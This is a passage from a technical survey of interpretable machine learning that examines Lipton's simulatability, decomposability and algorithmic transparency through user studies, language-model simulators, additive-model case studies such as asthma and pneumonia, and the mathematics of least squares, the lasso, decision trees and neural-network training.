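The advantage that trees had in the first study did not appear on every dataset. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict a neural network's classifications of wines and mushrooms from six attributes. One group had a tree of depth 2 or 3 to help them, another had a weighted sum of three or six attributes, and a third had a mixture of the two. The tree and the weighted sum only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of the examples, so a person who followed either one perfectly would have scored 90%.

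People who could see the tree predicted 79% of the mushroom classifications correctly, against 66% for people who could see the weights. The researchers think this is partly because the mushroom data is less linear and partly because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. The tree had no such advantage on wines, where people who had learned the weights predicted better from memory (72% against 64%). People with the tree dropped to 64% on both datasets when they could no longer see it, while people with the weights did about as well either way. Rules may be easier to follow when people can see them, but weights may be easier to remember. Doubling the number of weights or adding a level to the tree had no significant effect, unlike the increase from two features to eight in the apartment studies.

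Participants also had to change one attribute so that the network would give the other answer. On wines, people with the weights succeeded 44% of the time, and people with the tree 27%. This result fits the previous section's argument that finding such a change can require searching much of a tree, even though the tree here had a depth of only 2 or 3. However, the change had to work on the network, so some people may have read the tree correctly and still failed.

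In a preliminary study, 24 students described how they reached their answers. Some estimated the weighted sum in their heads, while others looked for the attributes that mattered most. Rawshan and colleagues built a program that imitates these strategies and fitted it to each participant's answers. When the program estimated sums for the wines, which have large values, it got only 48% right, no better than guessing. When it concentrated on the influential attributes, it got 73% right. If people are like the program, many of those who correctly predict a linear model's output are not doing the calculation that Lipton's definition describes.

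### Learning a linear model from examples

People find a linear model even harder to simulate when it has a weight for every word in a text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was right 88% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed how the model would classify each review, then edited the review to make the model less confident. During practice, one group saw the words highlighted according to their weights, but only after each guess. Nobody saw highlighting in the test rounds.

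The group that had seen the highlighting guessed the model's answer correctly 54.5% of the time, and the other group 53.1%. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 2.1 percentage points worse to 6.7 better, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. The participants failed to learn the model well enough from 20 practice reviews to predict its answers afterwards. This doesn't show that people can't calculate the model's output from its weights, because the participants didn't have the weights when they guessed.

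They may have learned something narrower. In the test rounds, people who had seen the highlighting lowered the model's confidence by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the others. The evidence for this difference is borderline, since the paper's text gives a p-value below 0.05 but the interval in its table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can remember a few words that push the model one way without knowing how all the words add up. Someone who remembers that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" can delete them from a review but still can't tell whether the full sum will lead the model to label it fake.

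### What lay participants and invented data leave out

Invented data prevents people from using what they already know to predict a model's decisions. With familiar data, a person can score well by giving the correct answer and hoping that the model agrees. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study in which people predicted an AI system's decisions over 20 trials, relies on the assumption that people without any relevant knowledge can beat chance only if they have understood something about the system's rule.

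But the intended users of these models usually know the subject. A doctor adding up a risk score may notice a mistake because the total looks wrong for the patient. She may also unknowingly replace the model's answer with her own opinion. Neither can happen in experiments where the inputs are called $a$ and $b$ or the patient is an alien. The apartment studies used real features, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they did not test data scientists or domain experts, or study fields such as medicine and the courts.

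Knowing some statistics may not be enough either. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They compared five ways of explaining neural networks that classified film reviews or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and comparisons with typical examples raised it by about 10 points on questions about edited inputs. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them on the edited inputs. The study doesn't show how well the students would have done with a small tree or scoring system in full view, because they worked with explanations of networks.

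Online participants also have less time and less reason to persist than many real users. Slack and colleagues paid $3.50 for the whole survey, so someone who spent half an hour on one network earned very little for their time. A scientist who studies a model for a week, or an attorney whose client may go to prison, might get much further. But some published scores come from selected participants. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, almost as many as they kept. Scores from people who pass such a check may overstate what an average user can do.

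The models were small as well. Slack and colleagues had planned to include one with ten inputs, but dropped it when pilot participants took too long. None of the experiments used a model close in size to a tree with a million leaves or a linear model with 10,000 weights. They also mainly tested single predictions. They came closest to testing whether someone could take in a whole model when they asked people to predict without seeing the tree or the weights, but those models had at most six weights or three levels of tests.

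### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the questions to language models instead. *ConSim* (2025) did this to compare explanations of text classifiers. It states that language models allow much larger experiments, which can show which human studies are worth running, but do not replace studies with people. It also cites earlier work in which the two kinds of study tended to reach similar conclusions.

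Language models are often too good at the task itself to be good stand-ins for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments. The classifier had got half of the test examples wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models given only a description of the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, a simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of its errors, which it could do without any information about the classifier if both tend to make the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly.

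Hiding the class names, as *ConSim* did in some of its tests, creates another problem, because an explanation can then help the simulator just by revealing what "Class 0" and "Class 1" stand for. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". Although it contains nothing about how the classifier works, it beat every other concept-based explanation they tested.

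A low score can be equally hard to interpret. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models sorted a system's outputs into four size categories. They were right 36% of the time without explanations and between 38% and 42% with them, a difference that was not significant. Since 29 of the 60 test cases were "medium", a simulator that always answered "medium" would have scored 48%. The explanations may have been useless, but simulators that score below that baseline are not a sensitive test of them.

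These three studies measure whether explanations help a simulator predict another model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) comes closer to Lipton's definition, because the language model receives the simple model itself as text and has to work out its output. Typically, it gets values for three features and has to give the prediction. The 43 questions cover models ranging from those with a single feature to sparse ones with 20. The researchers combine the pass rate on these questions with results on questions about the model's structure, and use the score to choose between models of different types. They call this score "agent interpretability". The name is accurate because a language model may be able to add up 20 products in a few seconds when a person may not.

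## Decomposability: does each part of the model mean something?

Decomposability is Lipton's second sense of transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's examples are a test in a decision tree, which might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model, which a person might describe as the strength of association between a feature and the output. People can work through a model correctly without knowing what any of its numbers stand for. Participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment had to do this because the inputs had no names.

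Some neural networks meet this definition. If the inputs of the small network in the first section, $a$ and $b$, are the temperatures of two rooms, one neuron computes how much warmer the first room is and the other computes how much warmer the second room is. The output is the difference between the two temperatures. But a typical neuron in a large trained network computes a weighted sum that nobody has a name for.

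Lipton links decomposability to intelligibility, as Lou, Caruana and Gehrke use the term in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). They study additive models and argue that users can easily interpret them because each curve involves only one feature, even though it can have any shape. Lipton's definition doesn't limit the number of parts. A linear model with 10,000 clearly named features could be decomposable, although one prediction would take a person 28 hours to work out by hand.

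Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if a person can interpret one or more meaningful portions of its prediction process independently. This is a weaker requirement than Lipton's decomposability, because the rest of the model can remain obscure. A program that counts the cells in a tissue sample and passes the count to a large neural network would be modular, since a doctor can check the count, but not decomposable. Murdoch and colleagues count some neural networks as modular to a degree, though they think these offer limited insight.

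### Three things a part can mean

An "intuitive explanation" of a weight could describe at least three things: the weight's effect on the model's output, the feature's association with the target in the data, or the feature's causal effect, meaning what would happen to the target if somebody changed the feature.

Lipton points out that a linear model can associate vaccination with either higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. For example, a hypothetical study might follow 2,000 people during a season when the vaccine has no effect. Within each age group, the people who get vaccinated are also more careful to avoid infection.

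| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Older | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

Linear regression on these data gives

$$\text{risk}=0.10-0.05\times\text{vaccinated}+0.20\times\text{older}.$$

The role of the weight −0.05 is clear: it lowers the predicted risk of a vaccinated person by five percentage points. But a reader who concludes that the vaccinated people in the study caught flu less often is wrong, because 21% of them caught it, against 14% of the others. A reader who concludes that the vaccine protected people is also wrong, because it did nothing. The weight does describe a narrower association, the one among people in the same age group. If the researcher drops age and fits the model again, the result is 0.14 + 0.07 × vaccinated, and the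 weight has changed sign. (Correlated features cause further problems for sparse linear models, which have a section of their own.)

Murdoch and colleagues use a similar case, a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard, as a warning. Harvard's researchers had fitted a logistic regression to admissions decisions and found a weight of −0.418 for applicants who were Asian and not from a low-income family. In the model, this weight cuts the odds of admission by about a third. The plaintiff's expert drew on that report to argue that Harvard was using race unfairly. Harvard's expert controlled for other variables and found that the effect was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed, because weights like these can at best establish an association.

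Murdoch and colleagues separate two kinds of accuracy. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, and predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. A correct reading of a weight's role is fully descriptively accurate, even if the model is bad. Neither kind of accuracy shows that a relationship is causal. Lipton, like Murdoch and colleagues, allows that an interpretable model can suggest causal hypotheses, which scientists must then test in other ways, such as by experiment.

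Few studies have tested decomposability with people, and Virgolin and colleagues note that nobody has prescribed a way to measure it. Their survey used random formulas whose variables had no real-world meaning, so it could test only whether people understood a variable's role in the computation.

### Inputs that mean something

Lipton's definition also requires each input to be interpretable by itself, which excludes some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Suppose a bank publishes a model but replaces its feature names with numbers. An outsider can use the weight of "feature 17", 0.8, to calculate what that feature adds to any score, but doesn't know whether it represents a late payment or a postcode.

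Engineered features, which people or programs compute from the original data, don't always make a model harder to understand. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where clouds and ice look alike. With help from climate scientists, the researchers designed three simple features that were enough to separate cloudy from clear images. These meant more to climate scientists than thousands of pixel values would have. In another project, a program broke down images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos into 21 patterns, which biologists could recognise as regions that later develop into organs. An engineered feature is understandable if the intended reader knows what it stands for, which depends on the reader as well as on the amount of processing.

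Lipton's own example of the problem is *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016), in which the researchers predicted diagnoses from the records of a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The measurements came at irregular times, so arranging them in regular time steps left many gaps. These gaps were informative. For some diseases, the choice of tests predicted the diagnosis as well as the results did, presumably because doctors order a test when they already suspect something. Recurrent neural networks, which process a series one step at a time, could use the gaps once the researchers added a yes-or-no feature to mark each missing value. Linear models could not use the gaps in this form, so the researchers had to prepare the data differently for them. Lipton later cited this work as a case in which linear models could approach the performance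 of recurrent networks only by giving up decomposability.

How serious this drawback is depends on the engineered features. A doctor could make sense of "share of hours without a glucose test", but probably not of a weighted mixture of twenty such shares. Comparing only the inputs also favours the network. Lipton's definition includes parameters and calculations, which seldom have an intuitive meaning in a recurrent network.

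Even a feature with a clear name can be easy to misread. A positive weight on "doctor ordered a glucose test" may reflect the doctor's suspicions more than the child's glucose level, and it doesn't mean that the test makes children ill.

### Additive models

Additive models come closest to Lipton's ideal, as long as their features are meaningful. The review *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) presents sums of single-feature functions as a notable class of decomposable functions. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) write the sum as a baseline $\beta_0$ plus one curve $f_j$ per feature, and require each curve to average zero over the training data. A positive value therefore raises the prediction and a negative value lowers it, relative to the baseline. A developer can also delete a curve without shifting the predictions up or down overall.

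Developers usually divide a continuous feature into intervals and give each interval one score. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) writes such a curve as

$$f_j(x_j)=\sum_k \omega_{j,k}\,\mathbf{1}[b_{j,k}<x_j\le b_{j,k+1}],$$

where the $b_{j,k}$ are the ends of the intervals, $\omega_{j,k}$ is the score for an interval and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Only one term of the sum is ever nonzero, so a person can read the curve as a table: find the interval that contains the value and take its score. As *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out, the plotted curves are an exact description of how the model computes a prediction, not an approximation like LIME's.

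Caruana and colleagues trained additive models to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, and about 11% of the patients had died. In their model, the curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. These scores are log odds, which the logistic function turns into a probability. The model adds them to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If a patient's other scores cancel out, the predicted risk is about 14% at age 86 (−2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85) and about 8% at age 40 (−2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47).

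The curve's details are harder to interpret. It jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of training. The curve also falls after 100, but the researchers suspect overfitting because the data include so few patients of that age. Each point's effect on the model's score is certain, but the evidence linking it to real deaths ranges from strong to doubtful. The heart rate curve has a more serious problem, because the data contain no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff apparently entered a zero for anything normal. The model still produces a score for a rate of 80, although no patient in the data has that rate recorded.

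Readable parts did not reduce accuracy here. Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model scored 0.854, logistic regression 0.843 and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) 0.846.

The same method also produced a model with 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to take in as a whole. It predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. To explain its predictions, Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much they contributed for each patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever and the numbers in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Each term is readable, but these four overlap so much that treating them as separate reasons would be unwise.

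### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data come from a mid-1990s project to use machine learning for triage. Patients with a high predicted risk of death would go to hospital, and those with a low risk would be treated at home. One method learned if-then rules from the data, including the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. If doctors had used the rule for triage, they might have sent these patients home without the treatment that kept their risk low.

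Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive care, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could find that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

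Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again in their additive model. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two effects the original project had not noticed. They suspected that early and aggressive treatment explained these effects too, and proposed deleting or redrawing the curves if further investigation confirmed it.

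The role of the asthma term was clear, and the association was true of the data. Only the causal reading, that asthma protects people from pneumonia, was false. Whether that matters depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, but doctors who use the model for triage would change that care.

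The case is good evidence that readable parts help people find dangerous patterns, but weaker evidence that people will find all of them. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted medical knowledge, and to explain it they needed to know about intensive care, which was not in the rule. An equally misleading pattern that agreed with doctors' expectations could have gone unnoticed.

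### Moving an effect without changing a prediction

Plain additive models can't represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore adds a small number of pair terms to the sum, each a function $f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$ of two features. The full pneumonia model includes terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which raised its AUC from 0.854 to 0.857. A reader can view each term as a heat map, which is harder to read than a curve.

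Pair terms also create a problem that plain additive models don't have. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that it is possible to move an effect from a single-feature curve (a main effect) into a pair term, or back, without changing any prediction. Suppose a model adds 1 to a patient's risk score if the patient both smokes and has diabetes, and otherwise adds nothing. Here are two ways to write it:

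| Patient | Version A: pair term only | Version B: constant + smoking + diabetes + pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Diabetes only | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 |

In version A, smoking has no effect of its own. In version B, it raises the score by 0.5, from −0.25 to +0.25. The two versions are the same function, but a doctor who wants to know whether smoking matters by itself would draw a different conclusion from each. Requiring every term to average zero, as Caruana and colleagues do, doesn't remove this ambiguity. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, version A meets that requirement after 0.25 is subtracted from the pair term and added to the constant, and smoking still has no effect of its own.

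Lengerich and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a stricter rule that each row and each column of a pair term's table must average zero. Their algorithm moves any remaining average into the single-feature curves, and then from the curves into the constant. This gives one standard version of the model, which is version B if the four kinds of patient are equally common. But the averages depend on how common each kind is. If only 10% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have diabetes, the effect of smoking in the standard version falls from 0.5 to 0.1. So a curve's meaning depends on the population as well as the model.

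The difference can be large in practice. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of California house prices in which the pair term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Applying their rule fixed this. The method of Lou and colleagues reduces the problem by fitting the single-feature curves before any pair terms. But when Lengerich and colleagues used that method to predict deaths in intensive care, their rule still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

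### Different curves from the same data

Even without pair terms, a curve can depend on the training method. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models with several methods on ten datasets. The four main methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, but their curves could differ a great deal.

One dataset records whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. A method that fits smooth curves found a strong effect of race. Another method, which repeatedly adjusts the curve of whichever feature reduces the error most, found almost none. Their AUCs were nearly the same, at 74.3% and 74.5%. Chang and colleagues explain that the second method can pick up the same information from stronger features that are correlated with race. A person checking the second model for racial bias would see a nearly flat curve for race and could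 wrongly conclude that the data contained no such bias. Similarly, if a developer removed asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained the model, related features such as wheezing might take over part of its effect.

The methods also differ in how well they can represent a sudden change. In data from another intensive care unit, a measure of oxygen absorption was often missing for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Risk in the data therefore drops sharply at exactly 332. Methods that build curves from many small decision trees captured the drop, while the smooth method could not represent it and distorted the curve between 300 and 600. The tree-based curves for blood pressure also dip near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors start stronger treatment at those values, which would make the dips a smaller version of the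 asthma effect.

They recommend tree-based methods partly because these can reveal such patterns, but their own simulations are a reason for caution. They kept the real patients' features and generated new outcomes from additive models whose curves they knew. Each method tended to do best when a model of its own type had generated the outcomes. When the true blood pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225.

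## Algorithmic transparency: is the training procedure understood?

The additive models at the end of the last section had different curves because different algorithms had trained them. Lipton's third sense of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm. Lipton writes that for linear models, for example, people understand the shape of the error surface, which is the loss plotted against the weights, and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. He thinks this may give some confidence in a system that retrains itself on new data.

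This definition combines several properties: whether training converges, whether it reaches the lowest possible loss, and whether only one set of weights has that loss. It also covers whether researchers can prove these things in advance or can only check them after training.

### Least squares

Linear regression without a penalty is also called least squares, because training minimises the sum of the squared errors. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w \times x$, with no constant, and the training pairs are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 7). The loss is

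$$(3-w)^2+(2-2w)^2+(7-3w)^2=14(w-2)^2+6.$$

The error surface is a parabola with its lowest point at $w=2$. It is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it, so it has no second valley where training could get stuck.

Gradient descent can find the lowest point by repeatedly moving the weight downhill by a step size $\eta$ times the slope. The slope here is $28(w-2)$, so each step multiplies the distance from 2 by $1-28\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$ that factor is −0.4, and a weight that starts at 0 moves to 2.8, 1.68 and 2.13, getting closer to 2 each time. With $\eta=0.1$ the factor is −1.8, and the weight moves to 5.6 and then −4.48, getting further away each time. Training converges from any starting point as long as $\eta$ is positive and below 1/14. The 14 is $1^2+2^2+3^2$, the sum of the squared inputs, so a researcher can choose a safe step size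 before seeing any of the outputs.

With several features, let $X$ be a table with one row per training pair and one column per feature. The best weights satisfy $X^\top X w = X^\top y$, and if $X^\top X$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

In the example, $X^\top X$ is 14 and $X^\top y$ is 28, which gives $w=2$ without gradient descent. $X^\top X$ has an inverse only if no column of $X$ is a weighted sum of the others.

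That condition fails when features are exactly collinear. Suppose a dataset gives floor area in both square metres and square feet, and one square metre is 10.76 square feet. If the best model adds 2,000 to the price for each square metre, it can give square metres a weight of 2,000 and square feet a weight of 0. It can also use weights of 3,076 and −100, because 3,076 − 100 × 10.76 = 2,000. The predictions are identical for every house, but a reader of the second model might think extra square feet make a house cheaper.

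The condition also fails whenever there are more features than training pairs. If the only training example is a house of 100 square metres with four rooms that sold for 200,000, a model without a constant fits it perfectly with either 2,000 per square metre and nothing per room, or nothing per square metre and 50,000 per room. These two solutions can also predict different prices for a new house. For one of the same size with five rooms, the first predicts 200,000 and the second 250,000.

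Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, notes that when the solution is not unique, at least one feature always has a positive weight in some solutions and a negative weight in others. He considers this the main reason students learn to distrust the weights of a regression with more features than data. Lipton's claim about linear models therefore needs a condition he doesn't mention.

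### The lasso

The lasso's penalty on the sum of the absolute weights removes much of this ambiguity. Tibshirani reviews the proof that for any positive $\lambda$, the solution is unique if the columns of $X$ are in general position. With $n$ training pairs, this means no column equals a weighted sum of $n$ or fewer of the others with weights that add up to 1, even after flipping the signs of some columns. If the features come from a continuous probability distribution, the columns are in general position with probability one, however many features there are. The same holds for logistic regression with the lasso penalty.

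Features that take only a few values, such as sex or a yes-or-no diagnosis, are the main exception. The simplest case is two identical columns. Suppose the lasso gives floor area a weight of 4.8, and an exact copy of that column is then added. The weights (4.8, 0), (2.4, 2.4) and (0, 4.8) are all solutions because they give the same predictions and the same penalty. The weights (6.8, −2) also give the same predictions, but their absolute values add up to 8.8, so their penalty is larger and they are not a solution.

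Tibshirani proves that this pattern is general. Any two lasso solutions for the same data and $\lambda$ make the same predictions on the training data and never give a feature opposite signs, but they can select different features. In an example with 5 data points and 10 features, one algorithm returned the nonzero weights −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497, while another returned −0.893, 0.869 and 0.624 and dropped the fourth feature. A scientist could conclude that the fourth feature matters, or that it doesn't, depending on the algorithm. Tibshirani also gives a method for calculating the range of values each weight can take across all the solutions.

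General position is sufficient but not necessary for a unique solution. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives an example in which the columns are not in general position but the solution is unique. It also derives a condition on the features that holds exactly when the solution is unique for every set of outputs.

A unique solution can still be arbitrary. If the dataset lists floor area in square metres and square feet without putting them on a common scale, the lasso has only one solution, and it drops square metres. A weight of about 186 per square foot has the same effect as 2,000 per square metre and costs much less in penalty. The mathematics of this choice is completely understood, but the choice reflects the units and not anything about houses. (Features that are nearly but not exactly collinear cause a different problem,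 unstable weights, which the next section covers.)

### Decision trees

Decision trees are easier to read than many linear models, but much harder to train optimally. Finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that always did it in polynomial time would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) notes that Hyafil and Rivest proved the first result of this kind in 1976, for trees whose tests can involve more than one feature.

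The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger tree is acceptable. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) considers algorithms that can query an unknown function on any input, as someone converting a trained black box into a tree can. Even if a tree with $s$ leaves computes the function exactly, finding a sufficiently accurate tree with at most $100s$ leaves is NP-hard, and the same is true for any other constant.

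Most software therefore uses a greedy method such as CART, which at each step picks the test that best separates the classes. This method is about as fast as sorting the data, but the tree can be arbitrarily larger than necessary (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*).

A greedy algorithm can build a larger decision tree than necessary. Suppose the correct output is "yes" when exactly one of two features, $a$ and $b$, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree that tests $a$ and then $b$ has four leaves and makes no mistakes. If we add a third feature, $c$, that matches the correct output a random 75% of the time, the greedy algorithm tests $c$ first because neither $a$ nor $b$ is useful alone. It then has to test $a$ and $b$ on both branches, which makes eight leaves. A second feature like $c$ would bring the total to 16, although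 four would still be enough.

Blanc, Lange and Tan studied a greedy heuristic for functions of yes-or-no features in *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019), and proved nearly matching upper and lower limits on the size of its trees. For some functions that a tree with $s$ leaves can compute, the heuristic builds a tree whose size grows faster than any fixed power of $s$. So researchers can understand a training algorithm well even if it sometimes gives bad results. If algorithmic transparency only requires understanding, greedy tree learning has a fair amount of it, but it lacks the guarantee of an optimal solution that Lipton gives as his example.

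Algorithms for optimal trees provide that guarantee in a different form. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, the algorithm from the first section. GOSDT minimises a score, the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ per leaf. As it searches, it keeps an upper bound on the lowest possible score, taken from trees it has already found, and a lower bound that no tree can beat.

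Suppose there are 100 patients, 40 of them at high risk, and $\lambda=0.01$. A tree with a single leaf that always predicts low risk scores 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41, which is the first upper bound. If five mistakes are unavoidable because patients with identical features had different outcomes, the first lower bound is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The algorithm then tries different splits and calculates bounds for the smaller problems they create, which brings the overall bounds closer together. When they meet, the tree is provably optimal. If the user stops the algorithm early with an upper bound of 0.12 and a lower bound of 0.10, no tree can improve the score by more than 0.02, the equivalent of two misclassified patients or two leaves.

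This certificate is weaker than the lasso's guarantee in two ways. It applies to one dataset and is available only when the search finishes, while a researcher can prove before collecting any data that the lasso solution will be unique. The optimal tree may also not be unique. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a tree that tests $b$ first is just as good as one that tests $a$ first.

The proof also covers only the trees that the algorithm was allowed to search. Some earlier methods saved time by never splitting a feature between two neighbouring data points of the same class. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. A program that uses the shortcut can prove that 92.2% is the best training accuracy among the trees it searches.

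NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and optimal methods have become practical for many real datasets. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the first optimal methods could handle only a few hundred data points, while recent ones can handle hundreds of thousands. In their comparison on 109 real datasets, optimal trees were on average smaller and more accurate than greedy ones, provided the researchers tuned the size limit. The difference persisted with more data, although greedy trees with no depth limit eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy of optimal trees. These greedy trees stayed larger and therefore harder to simulate as a whole.

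### Neural networks

In 2016, Lipton wrote that deep learning lacked algorithmic transparency. Its training methods were clearly powerful, but people did not understand how they worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on new problems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* made a similar point in 2019, adding that nobody can observe a deep network's whole error surface and that training has to approximate a solution.

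Even a network with two weights lacks the convex error surface of least squares. If the first neuron multiplies its input by $b$ and the second multiplies the result by $a$, the network computes $abx$. With (1, 1) as the only training pair, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. This loss is zero at $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, but 0.5 at the midpoint, where both weights are 0. The slope at the midpoint is zero, so gradient descent started there would never move.

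But it is possible to work out exactly what training does to this network. With very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(1-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(1-ab),$$

and it follows that $a^2-b^2$ stays constant throughout training. If the weights start at $a=2$ and $b=0$, the constant is 4, and training ends where $ab=1$ and $a^2-b^2=4$, at about $a=2.06$ and $b=0.49$. If they start at $a=1$ and $b=0$, they end at about 1.27 and 0.79. The two trained networks compute the same function with different weights, and the starting point determines which weights they have. Training can therefore be well understood even when the solution is not unique.

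Theory of this kind has advanced since Lipton wrote, but mostly for simplified networks. Theorists have proved that gradient descent can bring the training loss to zero from a random start in networks with extremely wide layers. In the best-known version, the weights hardly move from their starting values, so the result leaves out much of what practical networks learn in their inner layers. Developers of large language models often predict the final loss of a big training run by extrapolating from smaller ones. This partly answers Lipton's worry about whether training will work, although it relies on an observed pattern, not a proof. Neither advance shows what a particular network will learn, and in 2026 Stein and Raidl still treated learning opacity as a problem.

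### How the meaning changed

Two later surveys, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, use "algorithmic transparency" for the path from input to output. *Principles and Practice* counts nearest neighbours, which labels a new case by the most similar stored cases, as algorithmically transparent because the procedure is clear. Its only requirement is that a user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis.

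By that standard, neural networks seem to pass too, since the arithmetic that turns a network's inputs into its output is just as clear. Both surveys exclude networks because the loss is hard to understand and training only approximates a solution. They therefore judge nearest neighbours by how it makes predictions and neural networks by how they are trained.

| Model | Lipton's sense: is training understood? | The surveys' sense: is the path from input to output understood? |
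|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no redundant features | Yes, with a unique solution | Yes |
| Greedy decision tree | Partly; training always ends but can miss the best tree | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes, because training only stores the examples | Yes |
| Large neural network | Only in part | No, according to both surveys |

In government, "algorithmic transparency" often means disclosure. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for example, public bodies publish information about the algorithmic tools they use. A neural network can meet a disclosure requirement if its operator publishes the right documents, but a secret linear formula can't, even if its training has a unique solution. COMPAS's formula is secret, so it isn't transparent in this sense, whatever method produced it.

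### What a proof about training is good for

A proof that training has a unique solution doesn't help anyone interpret the weights. The two flu regressions in the previous section gave vaccination weights with opposite signs, although each was the unique least-squares solution for its features. The vaccine had no effect in either case. A proof that its weights were optimal would not have made the pneumonia model, which had a negative weight for asthma, any safer. Similarly, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found that even provably optimal sparse trees contain tests that a prediction doesn't need.

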